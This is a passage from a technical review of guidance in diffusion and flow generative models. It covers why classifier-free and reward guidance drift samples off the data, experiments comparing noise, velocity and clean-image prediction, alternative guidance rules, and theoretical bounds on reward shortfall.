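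In the simplest example, half the class follows a Gaussian centred at −3 and the other half a Gaussian centred at 3, both with variance 1. The unconditional model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the class made up all the data, an exact unconditional model would be identical to the conditional one, and guidance would have no effect at any γ. Any effect of guidance would then come from the coarseness of the unconditional model.

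The sampler starts from noise with mean 0 and variance 1. That is already the distribution that the unconditional model describes, so its velocity is zero. At γ = 3, the guided velocity is then

3 × conditional velocity − 2 × 0 = 3 × conditional velocity.

Pfrommer and colleagues show that this is also the velocity for a different mixture, which they call the auxiliary density, with peaks at −9 and 9 and variance 3. In general, guidance multiplies both each peak's distance from the centre and the variance by γ.

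The samples do not quite follow the auxiliary density, because reaching it would require starting noise with variance 3. The sampler's actual noise has variance 1, so its samples start closer to the centre and end closer to it as well. The final density is the auxiliary density multiplied by

W(x) = √γ × exp(−(γ − 1)/2 × z²),

where z is the point at which a standard Gaussian has the same share of its probability below z as the auxiliary density has below x. At γ = 3, W is about 1.73 at x = 6, 1.10 at x = 9 and 0.03 at x = 12. This nearly removes the outer side of each peak and pulls samples inward.

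The same calculation gives the endpoint of the median sample in the upper half. The positive half of the starting noise has a median of about 0.67. About 65% of noise with variance 3 lies below that value, and about 65% of the auxiliary density lies below 8.1, so the median sample ends at about 8.1. This is more than five standard deviations above the centre of the real cluster, which is at 3. About 93% of the samples in the upper half end above 6, compared with about 0.13% of the real data in that half.

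Because Gaussians have full support, the samples drift into regions of very low density rather than leave the support. The drift grows almost in proportion to γ, and the median is about 27 for γ = 10.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the width of the unconditional Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to the class in the example would have the class's overall variance, which is 10, instead of 1. If we use that variance and solve the sampler's equation numerically at γ = 3, the median of the upper half ends at about 3.4 instead of 8.1. Almost all the drift is gone, even though the unconditional model still has one peak where the data have two. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal variances is unrealistic and that an unconditional model should be much broader.

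This example also helps reconcile their account with the explanation from Karras and colleagues, in which contrast with a weaker model pulls samples back towards the data. In that explanation, the weaker model spreads too much probability over sparse regions, whereas the model in this example is too narrow. A poor unconditional model can therefore push samples outward if it is too narrow or pull them inward if it is too spread out.

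Pfrommer and colleagues checked their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the image generator FLUX.2 Klein and on models they trained on ImageNet. For each of four prompts or four classes, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength γ from 0 to 12 and grouped the images into clusters. Stronger guidance moved each cluster away from the average unconditional image, while there was no net movement along a random direction. This result was partly built into the test, because they defined the direction of movement using the cluster's position at γ = 12 and chose the random direction at right angles to it.

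A second, more informative test is the shape of the clusters. The theory predicts that the inward pull gives each cluster a longer tail towards the centre, and the image clusters did develop this tail at high γ.

The theory also predicts that samples concentrate around the image that the sampler would produce from zero noise. To test this with FLUX.2 Klein, the researchers chose prompts whose images fell into two groups, such as animals facing left or right. Starting from exactly zero noise gave badly distorted images, so they removed only the coarse patterns from the noise and used the group of the resulting images as the prediction. They then generated images from 512 ordinary noise samples at each strength γ, and a vision-language model sorted them into the two groups. In the five highlighted examples, the predicted group's share grew with γ, but the other group did not disappear. These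 examples overstate the typical effect because they had the largest increases among the prompts that began close to an even split.

All these tests compare generated images with other generated images. They support the predicted shifts and loss of variety, but they do not measure how far the guided images are from real photographs.

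## Experiments that vary the guidance or the sampler

If errors in the network's estimates cause drift, better estimates should reduce it even when the guidance stays the same. Lee and Lee tested this with training-free guidance, which steers a trained generator using an ordinary classifier trained on clean images. Such a classifier cannot classify noisy images, so the generator has to estimate the clean image at every step. They used a simple version called DPS (diffusion posterior sampling). The sampler gives the current estimate to the classifier, computes the gradient of the requested label's log-probability with respect to the noisy image, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the step.

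### How prediction errors reach the clean-image estimate

Lee and Lee write a noisy image as

z = t × clean image + (1 − t) × noise.

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, the reverse of its direction in earlier formulas. A network can learn to predict the noise, the velocity (the clean image minus the noise) or the clean image itself. For the first two, the sampler has to rearrange the formula to get its estimate:

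- from noise: clean image = (z − (1 − t) × noise) / t
- from velocity: clean image = z + (1 − t) × velocity

If the predicted noise is wrong by e, the clean-image estimate is wrong by e × (1 − t)/t, because the first formula multiplies the noise by 1 − t and divides it by t. An error of e in the predicted velocity makes the estimate wrong by e × (1 − t), and an error of e in a directly predicted clean image remains e.

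| Network predicts | Factor on the error | At t = 0.01 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | (1 − t)/t | 99 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Velocity | 1 − t | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clean image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noise prediction magnifies errors most at the start of sampling, when the pull back towards the data is weakest. That pull grows as 1/(1 − t)², from about 1 at t = 0.01 to 100 at t = 0.9. The classifier's gradient also passes back through the division by t, so the largest possible push from the classifier scales as 1/t.

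These factors explain less than they seem to. At t = 0.01 the noisy image is 99% noise, so a network that returned its input unchanged would predict the noise almost correctly. The factor of 99 makes noise prediction worse only if the network's error doesn't shrink along with t, and Lee and Lee cite earlier experiments in which it didn't. If the errors stay constant over a run that starts at t = 0.01, Lee and Lee's bound on the accumulated guidance error is only about 3.7 times as large for noise prediction as for clean-image prediction. The factor for velocity never exceeds 1, so by this measure velocity prediction should do better than clean-image prediction.

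A second proposed explanation for the worse results is that noise varies in every dimension of an image, while clean images vary in far fewer. If errors spread evenly over the dimensions a network has to predict, the error in predicted noise would be 68 to 87 times the error in a predicted clean image for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, before any magnification. Velocity contains both noise and image, so its error should fall in between.

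### A guided test with a known manifold

Lee and Lee checked this ranking on points from two lines that cross at right angles in a plane, with a little Gaussian noise to either side of each line. They placed the plane inside spaces of up to 512 dimensions. For each space, they trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted, and steered 10,000 samples from each network towards one of the lines. They counted a sample as on the manifold if it lay within the distance from it that contains 95% of real points.

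| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8% | 76.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Velocity | 96.2% | 97.5% | 91.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% |
| Clean image | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 72.4% | 93.3% |

In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the samples from the clean-image network stayed on the manifold, almost as many as for real data. Guidance of this strength therefore does not necessarily push samples off the manifold. Because all three networks had the same data, design and guidance rule, the result supports the view that guidance pushes samples off through errors in the estimate.

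The classifier gave the requested label to 87.3% of the velocity network's samples in 512 dimensions, although only 21.5% lay near the line. At least 65.8% of the samples therefore received the requested label despite lying away from the line.

Lee and Lee projected each sample back onto the plane before measuring it, so the on-manifold rates ignore departures into the other 510 dimensions and may be too high. A sample on the wrong line counted as off the manifold, although that is a graceful failure. Lee and Lee ran each setting only once, and the dip to 72.4% for clean-image prediction in 128 dimensions suggests that repeated runs could differ a good deal. All the rates are for a guidance strength of 10, so they do not show how many of each network's samples would have been off the manifold without guidance. A second dataset, made of two half-circles, gave the same ranking in 512 dimensions,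 with on-manifold rates of 0.0% for noise prediction, 11.2% for velocity prediction and 85.8% for clean-image prediction.

### Guided pictures of 143 bird species

Lee and Lee then tested published image generators. They matched 143 bird species to 30 broader bird classes in ImageNet, such as hummingbird. Classifier-free guidance steered each image towards the broad class, and DPS steered it towards one species. They used a second classifier, not involved in the guidance, to check whether the image showed the right species. They generated 9,152 images for each setting.

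The generated birds can score a high accuracy without looking real, because guidance follows the gradient of a classifier and can find patterns that raise the label's probability but don't make the picture resemble the species. Using a second classifier helps, but two classifiers trained on similar pictures can share the same weaknesses. FID against all of ImageNet is also misleading here, because it rises even when guidance succeeds and every image shows a particular bird.

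Lee and Lee therefore introduced Child FID, which compares the guided images with real photographs of the target domain. If guidance succeeds, FID against ImageNet should rise while Child FID falls. If both rise, the images are getting worse. They compared three generators at settings with nearly equal accuracy:

| Generator | Predicts | Accuracy | Child FID | Child FID before species guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
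| DiT-XL/2 | Noise | 26.7% | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Velocity | 26.6% | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| JiT-H/16 | Clean image | 26.6% | 32.9 | 41.0 |

The gap between DiT and JiT-H is 5.2 points, of which 1.8 existed before species guidance began. The rest could reflect samples leaving the data or a loss of variety. DiT had the highest precision of any generator tested (up to 0.24, versus about 0.17 to 0.19 for the JiT models), so more of its images fell close to real bird photographs. Its recall never exceeded about 0.49, while JiT-H reached up to 0.59. Under strong guidance, DiT often repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. This is mainly a distribution shift, although DiT's precision also fell to 0.19 at the strongest setting.

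DiT's Child FID also kept falling as guidance grew stronger, reaching 36.7, so it never showed the pattern that Lee and Lee treat as the sign of damage. PixelFlow, which predicts velocity, did show that pattern. Its Child FID fell from 44.1 to 36.2 and then rose to 47.7, while its accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.1%. JiT-H's Child FID also rose after its low point, but only from 30.6 to 31.4.

Child FID does not measure whether each image resembles its own species, because Lee and Lee pooled the generated images of all species and compared them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 species. The score also depends on the mix of species and on framing, since the reference photographs are cropped so that the bird fills at least half the picture.

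A style-transfer test gives clearer evidence of catastrophic failure. The guidance pushed images towards the style of a painting, and a classifier measured how often their original subject was still recognisable. At DiT's strongest setting, the recognition rate fell from 89% to 1.5%. At JiT-H's strongest setting, the rate was still 49.5%, and the images matched the style slightly better than DiT's.

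Lee and Lee admit that the generators differ in more than what they predict. DiT and SiT work on compressed codes, while JiT and PixelFlow work on pixels, and the four also vary in design and size. No single comparison isolates the prediction target, so the conclusion depends on several imperfect comparisons agreeing. DiT and SiT are the closest match, with the same architecture, size and training data, but they used different samplers. JiT and PixelFlow both work on pixels, but PixelFlow generates each image in four stages. Model size, at least, cannot explain the ranking, since the smallest JiT, with 131 million parameters, reached a Child FID of 31.3, while DiT, with 675 million, never got below 36.7.

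Lee and Lee rejected the obvious remedy of retraining one network three ways, to predict noise, velocity or clean images, because Li and He had found that noise prediction hardly works on pixels. Without a classifier gradient, Li and He's FID was 372 for noise, 97 for velocity and 8.6 for clean images.

Larger JiT networks seem to tolerate strong guidance better, so drift at high guidance may fade as a network improves. From each network's best guidance setting to the strongest one, Child FID rose by 1.9 points for the smallest JiT and by 0.8 for each of the two larger ones. These differences are small and come from single runs.

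### Extrapolation and the CFG++ update

Other researchers have changed the guidance rule and checked whether the images improved. A rule can help for reasons other than the one its designers had in mind, so an improvement doesn't establish the cause of drift, although people often treat it as evidence.

A DDIM step first estimates the clean image, then adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level. Ordinary classifier-free guidance uses the guided prediction for both parts. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, argue that each part causes drift. Extrapolation can take the clean-image estimate off a surface made of flat pieces, and adding back guided noise then shifts the sample again. They change both parts:

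- The clean-image estimate becomes unconditional estimate + λ × (conditional estimate − unconditional estimate), with λ between 0 and 1, so it stays between the two.
- The noise that the sampler adds back is the unconditional prediction.

This looks as if it removes extrapolation altogether, but some algebra shows otherwise. Let s be the ratio of noise to signal before a step and s′ the ratio after it. A DDIM step with CFG++ then gives exactly the same result as an ordinary guided step with

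γ = λ × s / (s − s′).

If the ratio falls by 8% in a step, λ = 1 is the same as ordinary guidance at γ = 12.5. Chung and colleagues report that, with 50 steps, λ = 1 has a similar effect to ordinary guidance at about 12.5. The main difference is in the timing, because s′ is zero in the last step, so γ equals λ and cannot exceed 1, whereas ordinary guidance keeps its full strength to the end. Shorter steps raise the equivalent γ, so the same λ gives stronger guidance when the sampler takes more steps.

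Chung and colleagues report better images and a smoother path from noise to image, without the sudden jumps in colour that ordinary guidance produces early on. They also report more accurate inversion, which means running the sampler backwards from an image to its starting noise so that a forward run recovers the image. Inversion tests whether the sampler can retrace a path, but a smooth path can still end away from the data. In a survey of 17 papers on guidance methods, Lee and Lee found that 15 reported neither precision nor recall. Chung and colleagues' paper, *CFG++*, was one of the 15 and instead reported scores such as FID and the similarity of pairs of images.

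*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* independently tests Rect-CFG++, which extends the method to flow models but takes about twice the compute. On Stable Diffusion 3 at γ = 15, Rect-CFG++ lowered FID from 39.19 to 33.36. The idea is useful at high γ, whether or not extrapolation is the reason.

### Overlong codes and rotation

*Angle Domain Guidance* attributes colour distortion to the vector length of the compressed codes that many image generators work on. Codes of real images roughly follow a high-dimensional Gaussian, so they lie near a shell of fixed radius. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, stronger guidance produced longer codes, which decoded into more saturated pictures.

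The paper proves that this can happen with exact scores, using a mixture of Gaussians with equal variances in which the requested class is at the outer edge. From the same starting noise, guided sampling always ends further out than ordinary sampling. As in the Gaussian example of Chidambaram and colleagues, guidance itself moves samples outwards into regions of low density.

The proposed remedy is to turn the conditional clean-image estimate away from the unconditional one instead of extrapolating. The sampler measures the angle between the two and turns the conditional estimate further by γ − 1 times that angle, up to 60 degrees. If both estimates have length 1, the angle is 20 degrees and γ is 4, ordinary guidance gives an estimate of length 1.56, while the new rule gives one of length 1.14. The new rule increases the length a little because its formula is not an exact rotation, but never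 to more than √2 times the length of the conditional estimate.

This rule removes excess length, whatever caused it. In tests on captions from the COCO image collection, it produced images that matched the text better and had more natural colours than those made with ordinary guidance. Code length is the closest thing to a measure of distance from the data in the evidence from large image generators, because a code far outside the shell is unlike the codes of real images. But a code can have the right length and still decode into a distorted picture, since almost every direction in the space has points on the shell.

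### Removing the part of the push that leaves the surface

Guidance could also cause drift because part of its gradient points away from the data surface. In *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, He, Murata and colleagues (2024) try to remove that part from training-free guidance. They apply the gradient directly to the clean-image estimate and then add the predicted noise back. In one version, they first pass the estimate through an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs it. Changes that the autoencoder cannot represent don't affect the reconstruction, so the gradient should run along the surface. In another version, they adjust the compressed code and decode the result.

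They prove that noisy samples then stay where noised data normally concentrate, if the data lie in a flat subspace, the diffusion model is exact and the gradient runs along the subspace. The proof covers only movement off the subspace, so a sample could still move along it past the edge of the data. It also doesn't cover the effects of score error.

In their main test with faces, they steered samples towards a reference person. KID (the kernel Inception distance) compares generated and real sets much as FID does, and face mismatch is the distance between a sample and the reference in a face-recognition network. Lower is better for both.

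| Method | KID | Face mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 |
| Guided, no projection | 0.0473 | 0.516 |
| Guided through the autoencoder | 0.0467 | 0.531 |
| Guided through the compressed code | 0.0445 | 0.579 |

Guidance through the code brought KID almost back to its unguided level but raised face mismatch by 12%. Weaker guidance could have had a similar effect. The mismatch figures are also biased in favor of every guided method, because the same face-recognition network provided both the guidance and the score. In a second test, the methods restored detail to low-resolution faces, and projection made the results much more realistic.

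He and colleagues also plot what they call deviation from the manifold, which is the inner product of the score's direction and the guidance gradient's direction. At low noise the score points almost straight at the manifold, so a value near zero means that the guidance runs along it. The plot does show that the autoencoder removes the part of the guidance perpendicular to the manifold. But the value doesn't measure distance, and a sample already far from the data would also get zero if the guidance ran parallel to the manifold.

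*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* removes a similar part from classifier-free guidance. Let g be the difference between the conditional and unconditional velocities. Adding g to a flow leaves the distribution at every noise level unchanged only if

divergence of g + g · score = 0.

The divergence is positive where the push spreads samples apart and negative where it squeezes them together. The second term measures whether the push moves samples towards denser or sparser regions. The paper defines off-manifold drift as a departure from the balance between these two terms, so guidance that crowded all its samples into the middle of the requested disc would cause drift even though none of them left the support. A push that kept the balance would leave the final distribution unchanged.

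The sampler, AdaMaG, reduces the part of g that is parallel to the score and weakens the rest as the noise disappears. The parallel part is easy to compute, but the divergence of g takes too much computation to calculate during sampling. In separate measurements, it stayed small for most of a run and rose sharply near the end, so the schedule weakens guidance there.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5, AdaMaG lowered FID from 35.61 to 32.18 at γ = 7 and from 52.65 to 40.78 at γ = 15. A tuned version of APG, an earlier method that rescales and caps the guidance, did better at γ = 15, with an FID of 37.31. Thirty people compared AdaMaG with ordinary guidance on 30 prompts, with each method at its best strength. They preferred AdaMaG overall in 60% of cases and ordinary guidance in 10%.

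In an ablation, reducing the parallel part cut FID from 32.64 to 31.39, and adding the schedule cut it further to 29.29, so the schedule mattered more. Under the recommended schedule, guidance strength falls to a sixteenth of its starting value by halfway through a run, unless it reaches a set minimum first. Weaker guidance late in a run would reduce harm from score error, coarse steps and guidance itself, so we cannot tell from the improvement which of them caused the harm.

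Researchers also disagree about when guidance does harm. *CACFG* describes interval guidance, which switches guidance off at both high and low noise. Its designers hold that early guidance commits samples too soon to a few kinds of image, and that late guidance has little effect. AdaMaG instead applies its strongest guidance at the start of sampling. Part of the disagreement may arise because interval guidance is meant to preserve variety, while AdaMaG is meant to prevent saturated colours and other artefacts.

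*Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) also weakens movement off the surface. It includes a test on data shaped like a thin spiral, where the true distance is known. Under ordinary guidance, samples quickly left the band around the curve and cut across the empty space. The paper plots the distance over the whole run, but a large distance midway matters less than one at the end, because guided paths can swing out and return.

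### What image scores leave open

None of these experiments on real images could measure a sample's off-support deviation, because the support of photographs is unknown. A lower FID may mean only that a new rule restored variety that strong guidance had removed.

Comparing rules at the same nominal strength does not help much, because the same number means different things under different rules. A fair comparison would match the rules on how well their samples follow the prompt, then measure each sample's distance from real images. Identifying the cause of the remaining drift would also require varying the network's accuracy and the number of steps separately while keeping the guidance fixed. He et al. tested 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they also cut the guidance weight by half or more as the steps increased, so the two effects can't be separated.

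### Steering away from a weaker version of the same model

One way round the missing support is to damage a good model deliberately and see whether guidance repairs it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, did this to test autoguidance. Autoguidance keeps the usual formula but replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the conditional one:

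guided prediction = w × stronger model + (1 − w) × weaker model.

Both models receive the same label, so the difference between them reflects their quality and not the label. In practice the weaker model is smaller or has had less training.

For the test, they started with a model that had an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet and damaged it with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units. Dropout of 5% raised FID to 4.98, and dropout of 10% raised it to 15.00. Using the 5% model as the stronger one and the 10% model as the weaker one, with w = 2.25, brought FID down to 2.55.

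Simple arithmetic suggests why this works. Suppose 5% dropout adds an error e to each prediction and 10% adds 2e in the same direction. The guided prediction then has an error of

w × e + (1 − w) × 2e = (2 − w) × e,

which is zero at w = 2, close to the value that worked best. The repair depends on the two models making similar mistakes. If their errors pointed in unrelated directions, extrapolation would add to them.

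This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that extrapolation itself drives samples off the data, since autoguidance extrapolates past both predictions and improves the samples. The effect depends on the direction of the difference between the two predictions. The undamaged model provides a reference that ordinary image experiments lack, although matching its FID does not prove that every image recovered.

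Karras and colleagues also used a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a thin, branching tree. Unguided sampling from a small network left many outliers between the branches. Classifier-free guidance at a strength of 4 removed the outliers but left whole branches without samples. Autoguidance moved the samples closer to the data without systematically losing any branch. In this example the drift came from the network, and both kinds of guidance reduced it.

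With undamaged networks, autoguidance reached FIDs of 1.01 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and 1.25 at 512×512, both records at the time. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) does without a second model by turning on dropout in the main one to get the weaker prediction.

### When the input itself is unfamiliar

Guidance may also do harm when the label or other input is unlike anything in the training data. In *Off-Manifold Robustness in Synthesizer Inversion with Joint Distribution Flow Matching*, Hayes (2026) trained flow models to predict the synthesizer settings that would recreate a given sound. The training pairs came from the synthesizer because nobody knows the right settings for a recording of a real sound, such as a drum. Hayes then tested the models on 10,000 such recordings.

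The baseline model uses a separate network to summarise the sound. On the Surge XT synthesizer, its error in recreating the sound was 10.38 for synthesizer audio and 15.50 for real recordings. Guidance modestly reduced the error on synthesizer audio, but on real recordings the error rose steadily as guidance grew stronger. On a second synthesizer, Dexed, guidance had almost no effect on the error for real recordings.

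Hayes suggests that guidance amplifies predictions that are already biased on unfamiliar inputs. That would fit the theory of imperfect scores, but he did not measure the bias directly. The error is the difference between the recreated sound and the recording, and some of it is unavoidable because the synthesizer cannot make every sound.

Hayes's other models improved with guidance on the same recordings, so unfamiliar input cannot fully explain the baseline's failure. One of them, like the baseline, had trained only on clean synthesizer audio, but it processed the sound and the settings together in a single network. Hayes therefore links the baseline's failure to its architecture. His best models also trained on partly noised sounds, which exposed them to inputs other than clean synthesizer audio. One of these had an error of 7.68 on real recordings, about half the baseline's, even though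 its training data included no real recordings.

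## Theory of how drift limits the reward obtained

A generator must extrapolate when asked for a reward higher than any in the training data. Yuan and colleagues analyzed such requests in 2023, introduced the term "off-support deviation", and proved a limit on how far the reward obtained can fall short of the reward requested.

### Requesting a particular reward

Each sample in their model is a list of D numbers, but the data all lie in a flat subspace of only d dimensions, where they follow a Gaussian. A few samples have grades and a much larger number have none. The true reward is

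linear reward for the position within the subspace − penalty for the distance from the subspace.

The penalty represents constraints that the data always satisfy. For example, a designed protein that is unlike natural ones is often unstable, which makes it useless even if it is good in other respects.

Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to the graded samples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small charge for large coefficients.
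2. Use this learned reward to grade all the other samples, adding a little noise.
3. Train a diffusion model on those samples, with the grade as the label.
4. Ask the model for samples with grade a.

Decision Diffuser, which plans movements, also takes a desired reward as an input. The regression cannot learn the penalty for leaving the subspace, because every graded sample lies inside it. The learned reward therefore cannot be used to detect when a sample has left the subspace.

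Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in every direction of the *d*-dimensional subspace and the linear reward has a slope of 1. Rewards in the data then follow a standard Gaussian, and requesting reward *a* means requesting samples centred *a* standard deviations from the mean. The highest reward among 65,536 training samples would typically be about 4.3. The average squared length of the requested samples is *a*² + *d* − 1. When *d* = 16, this average is 16 at *a* = 1, the same as for the data, but 31 at *a* = 4 and 271 at *a* = 16.

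### Three parts of the shortfall

The shortfall is the target reward *a* minus the average true reward of the generated samples. Yuan and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most the sum of a reward-estimation error, a diffusion error within the subspace and a loss off the subspace.

The reward-estimation error arises because the regression gets the slope slightly wrong, which matters more for longer samples. With n₂ graded samples, the bound is proportional to

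√(a² + d) × √(d × log n₂ / n₂).

This term hardly changes until a reaches about √d, then grows in proportion to a. Quadrupling the number of grades roughly halves it. The same term appears in the theory of offline bandits, where the task is to pick the best option from records of past choices, which contain little information about rarely chosen options. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) uses the same measure of shortfall and also draws the comparison with offline bandits.

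The diffusion error within the subspace arises because the generator does not quite produce the distribution requested. With n₁ ungraded samples, its bound is proportional to

a × shift(a) × ((Dd² + D²d) / n₁)^(1/6).

Here shift(a) is the square root of the ratio of the score error at the requested reward to the average score error over the training data. In a special case where the covariance of the data is known, Yuan and colleagues show that shift(a) grows no faster than the larger of a and d. The bound is therefore linear in a up to a = d and quadratic beyond that. They describe a = d as the point where the training data stop covering the requested samples.

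The quadratic growth probably begins earlier than that. The paper's appendix first derives the larger of a and √d, then replaces √d with d, which is valid but loosens the bound. If √d were kept, the quadratic growth for d = 16 would begin at a = 4 instead of a = 16. The proof also replaces the typical length of a sample, about √(a² + d), with a. Without that step, the bound is nearly flat up to a = √d and quadratic afterwards.

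The loss off the subspace depends on how far samples drift from it. For data in a flat subspace, guidance could not increase this distance if the scores were exact. But a trained network learns a slightly tilted version of the subspace, which moves long samples further from the true one than short samples. With a tilt of one degree along the reward direction, a sample of length 4 is 0.07 from the true subspace and one of length 16.5 is 0.29 from it. Requesting a higher reward a amplifies this model error, so one part of the bound on the average distance grows as √(a² + d). The other part, which does not depend on a, is the noise left by stopping the sampler early.

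| Part of the shortfall | Growth of the bound at high a | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-estimation error | Proportional to a | 4 times as many graded samples |
| Diffusion error within the subspace | Proportional to a² | 64 times as many ungraded samples |
| Distance from the subspace due to the tilt | Proportional to a | 16 times as many ungraded samples |

If the penalty is proportional to the squared distance, the loss off the subspace also grows as a², so requesting a higher reward can lower the reward obtained. If the shortfall were 0.05 × a², for example, the reward obtained would peak at 5 for a request of 10 and fall to zero for a request of 20. The theorem gives only upper limits on the shortfall, so it allows such a fall but doesn't prove that it must happen.

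In a later overview, Chen and colleagues say that the reward-estimation error is often the largest part. The 2023 bounds support this only if ungraded samples are extremely plentiful, since n₁ would have to grow as the cube of n₂ for the diffusion error to shrink as fast as the reward-estimation error. For the sample sizes in the 2023 paper's simulation, the last factor in the diffusion bound is about 1.04, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues did not try to make their bounds tight and expect that a sharper analysis would need less data.

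The result also depends heavily on the reward being linear and the data Gaussian. Yuan and colleagues prove a second version for neural networks and more general rewards. In that version, with d = 16 and the least smooth reward they allow, halving the reward-estimation part takes about 2^18 (262,144) times as many grades.

*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) extends the method to people's choices between pairs of samples. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers x to x′ is

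exp(reward of x) / (exp(reward of x) + exp(reward of x′)).

A sample whose reward is 1 higher than another's then wins 73% of the comparisons between them. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting limit on the shortfall has a similar form.

### A sign error in the penalty

The formula for the true reward in the main text of the 2023 paper adds a term that is zero on the subspace and never decreases with distance from it. Taken literally, the formula implies that leaving the subspace would raise the reward. This contradicts the surrounding text, and the paper's appendix subtracts the term when it treats general rewards.

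The follow-up papers changed the sign convention. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* defines the off-subspace term so that it is never positive, which makes it a penalty, but then adds it to the shortfall unchanged, so drift would make the shortfall look smaller. Chen and colleagues take the term's absolute value so that drift increases the shortfall, as everyone evidently intended.

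The description of the simulation has the same problem. It gives the reward as the linear part plus 5 times the squared distance from the subspace, so a sample 2 units away would gain 20. The reported rewards fall as the distance grows, so the code almost certainly subtracted this term.

### The 2023 experiments

Yuan and colleagues simulated data with d = 16 and D = 64, training the reward on 8,192 graded samples and the diffusion model on 65,536 samples. They then generated 2,048 samples for each requested reward and averaged the results over five runs. As the requested reward increased, the average reward obtained at first rose almost in line with it. Beyond a certain point, the average fell, while both the distribution shift and the off-support deviation increased quickly. The rewards of individual samples also became more scattered and mostly fell below the request. These results agree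 with the theory, but the paper does not report how much of the lost reward came from the shift and how much from the deviation.

The image test steered Stable Diffusion v1.5. To have a true reward that they could compute exactly, Yuan and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with random weights. The resulting score happened to favour colourful natural scenes over dull ones. They graded the CIFAR-10 pictures with it, added noise to the grades and trained a separate network to predict them. The gradient of that second network then steered the generator, with a push proportional to

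guidance level × (requested reward − predicted reward).

The experiment covered five guidance levels and target rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 100 images for each combination. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. In the sample images, the colours became more vivid before the images deteriorated.

Even a request for a reward of 1 was extreme, since it was well above the 0.4 cutoff that Yuan and colleagues used when they looked for typical high-reward images from the unguided generator. Raising the requested reward also strengthens the guidance. For an image with a predicted reward of 0.4, the guidance is 26 times as strong with a request for 16 as with a request for 1. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of a high target from that of strong guidance. It also did not measure distance from real images. Both experiments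 are now mainly of historical interest, because later work uses much larger generators and rewards trained on human judgements.

### The reward tilt and its exact sampler

The reward tilt weights the data by exp(λ × reward), which favours high rewards without specifying a particular value. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, ask why guided samplers fail to produce this tilted distribution even when the generator and the reward are both exactly right.

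The exact sampler needs to know the prospects of each noisy sample. Let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean sample, and let h_t(x) be the average of exp(λ × reward) over all the clean samples that a noisy sample x could become. The sampler then adds

((1 − t) / t) × gradient of log h_t(x)

to the generator's velocity. At each noise level, this produces the same distribution as tilting the clean data and then adding noise. Label guidance misses its target because it does these in the opposite order.

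The formula works only if the final sample is independent of the starting noise. Otherwise some starting points would tend to lead to higher rewards, and the sampler would have to start from those points more often. A "memoryless" schedule ensures this independence when the sampler simulates possible endings, by adding a lot of noise early in the run. This schedule requires infinite noise at t = 0, so practitioners use schedules that add less noise. These move the mean too little and leave too much variance.

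The larger difficulty is computing h_t, which requires averaging over every possible ending at every step. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs by Moitra and colleagues that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist.

### Why a single guess overshoots

Practical samplers estimate h_t from k guesses at the clean sample, and k is usually small. The resulting push is an average of the pushes from each guess, weighted in proportion to exp(λ × reward). If the reward falls with squared distance from a peak, guesses near the peak get the most weight and push the least, so averaging over all possible clean samples gives a gentle push. With k = 1, the single guess always gets full weight, so over many steps distant guesses, which push hardest, count as much as near ones.

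In a one-dimensional example, the data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward is −(x − 3)², which peaks at 3. With λ = 1, the one-guess push is on average 3 times too strong at the start of the run, 2 times too strong halfway through and about 1.02 times too strong at t = 0.9. Shorter steps average out the randomness of the guesses but do not remove this bias.

For data with variance v, the exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2λv / (1 + 2λv) of the way to the peak and leaves a variance of v / (1 + 2λv). The one-guess sampler leaves a variance of v × exp(−2λv). The table gives the results for v = 1.

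| λ | Movement of the mean towards the peak, exact tilt | Same, one guess | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 0.14 | 0.0025 |

At λ = 1, the exact tilt has its mean at 2, while the one-guess samples centre on 3.23, past the reward's peak. Only 0.13% of the data lie above 3, compared with 4% of samples from the exact tilt and 73% from the one-guess sampler. The one-guess sampler obtains a higher average reward, −0.19 against −1.33, but its KL divergence from the data is 5.8 instead of 2.2. Because the objective weights reward and divergence equally at λ = 1, the 3.6 increase in divergence outweighs the gain of about 1.1 in reward.

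The samples stay on the support but concentrate in a region with little data, where a real generator's score is likely to be less accurate.

Some samplers follow the generator's deterministic path to a single endpoint instead of drawing a random guess. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that one of these, flow map reward guidance, never moves the mean past the peak. But it collapses the samples even more, leaving a variance of about 0.002 in the λ = 1 case.

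### More guesses and weaker early guidance

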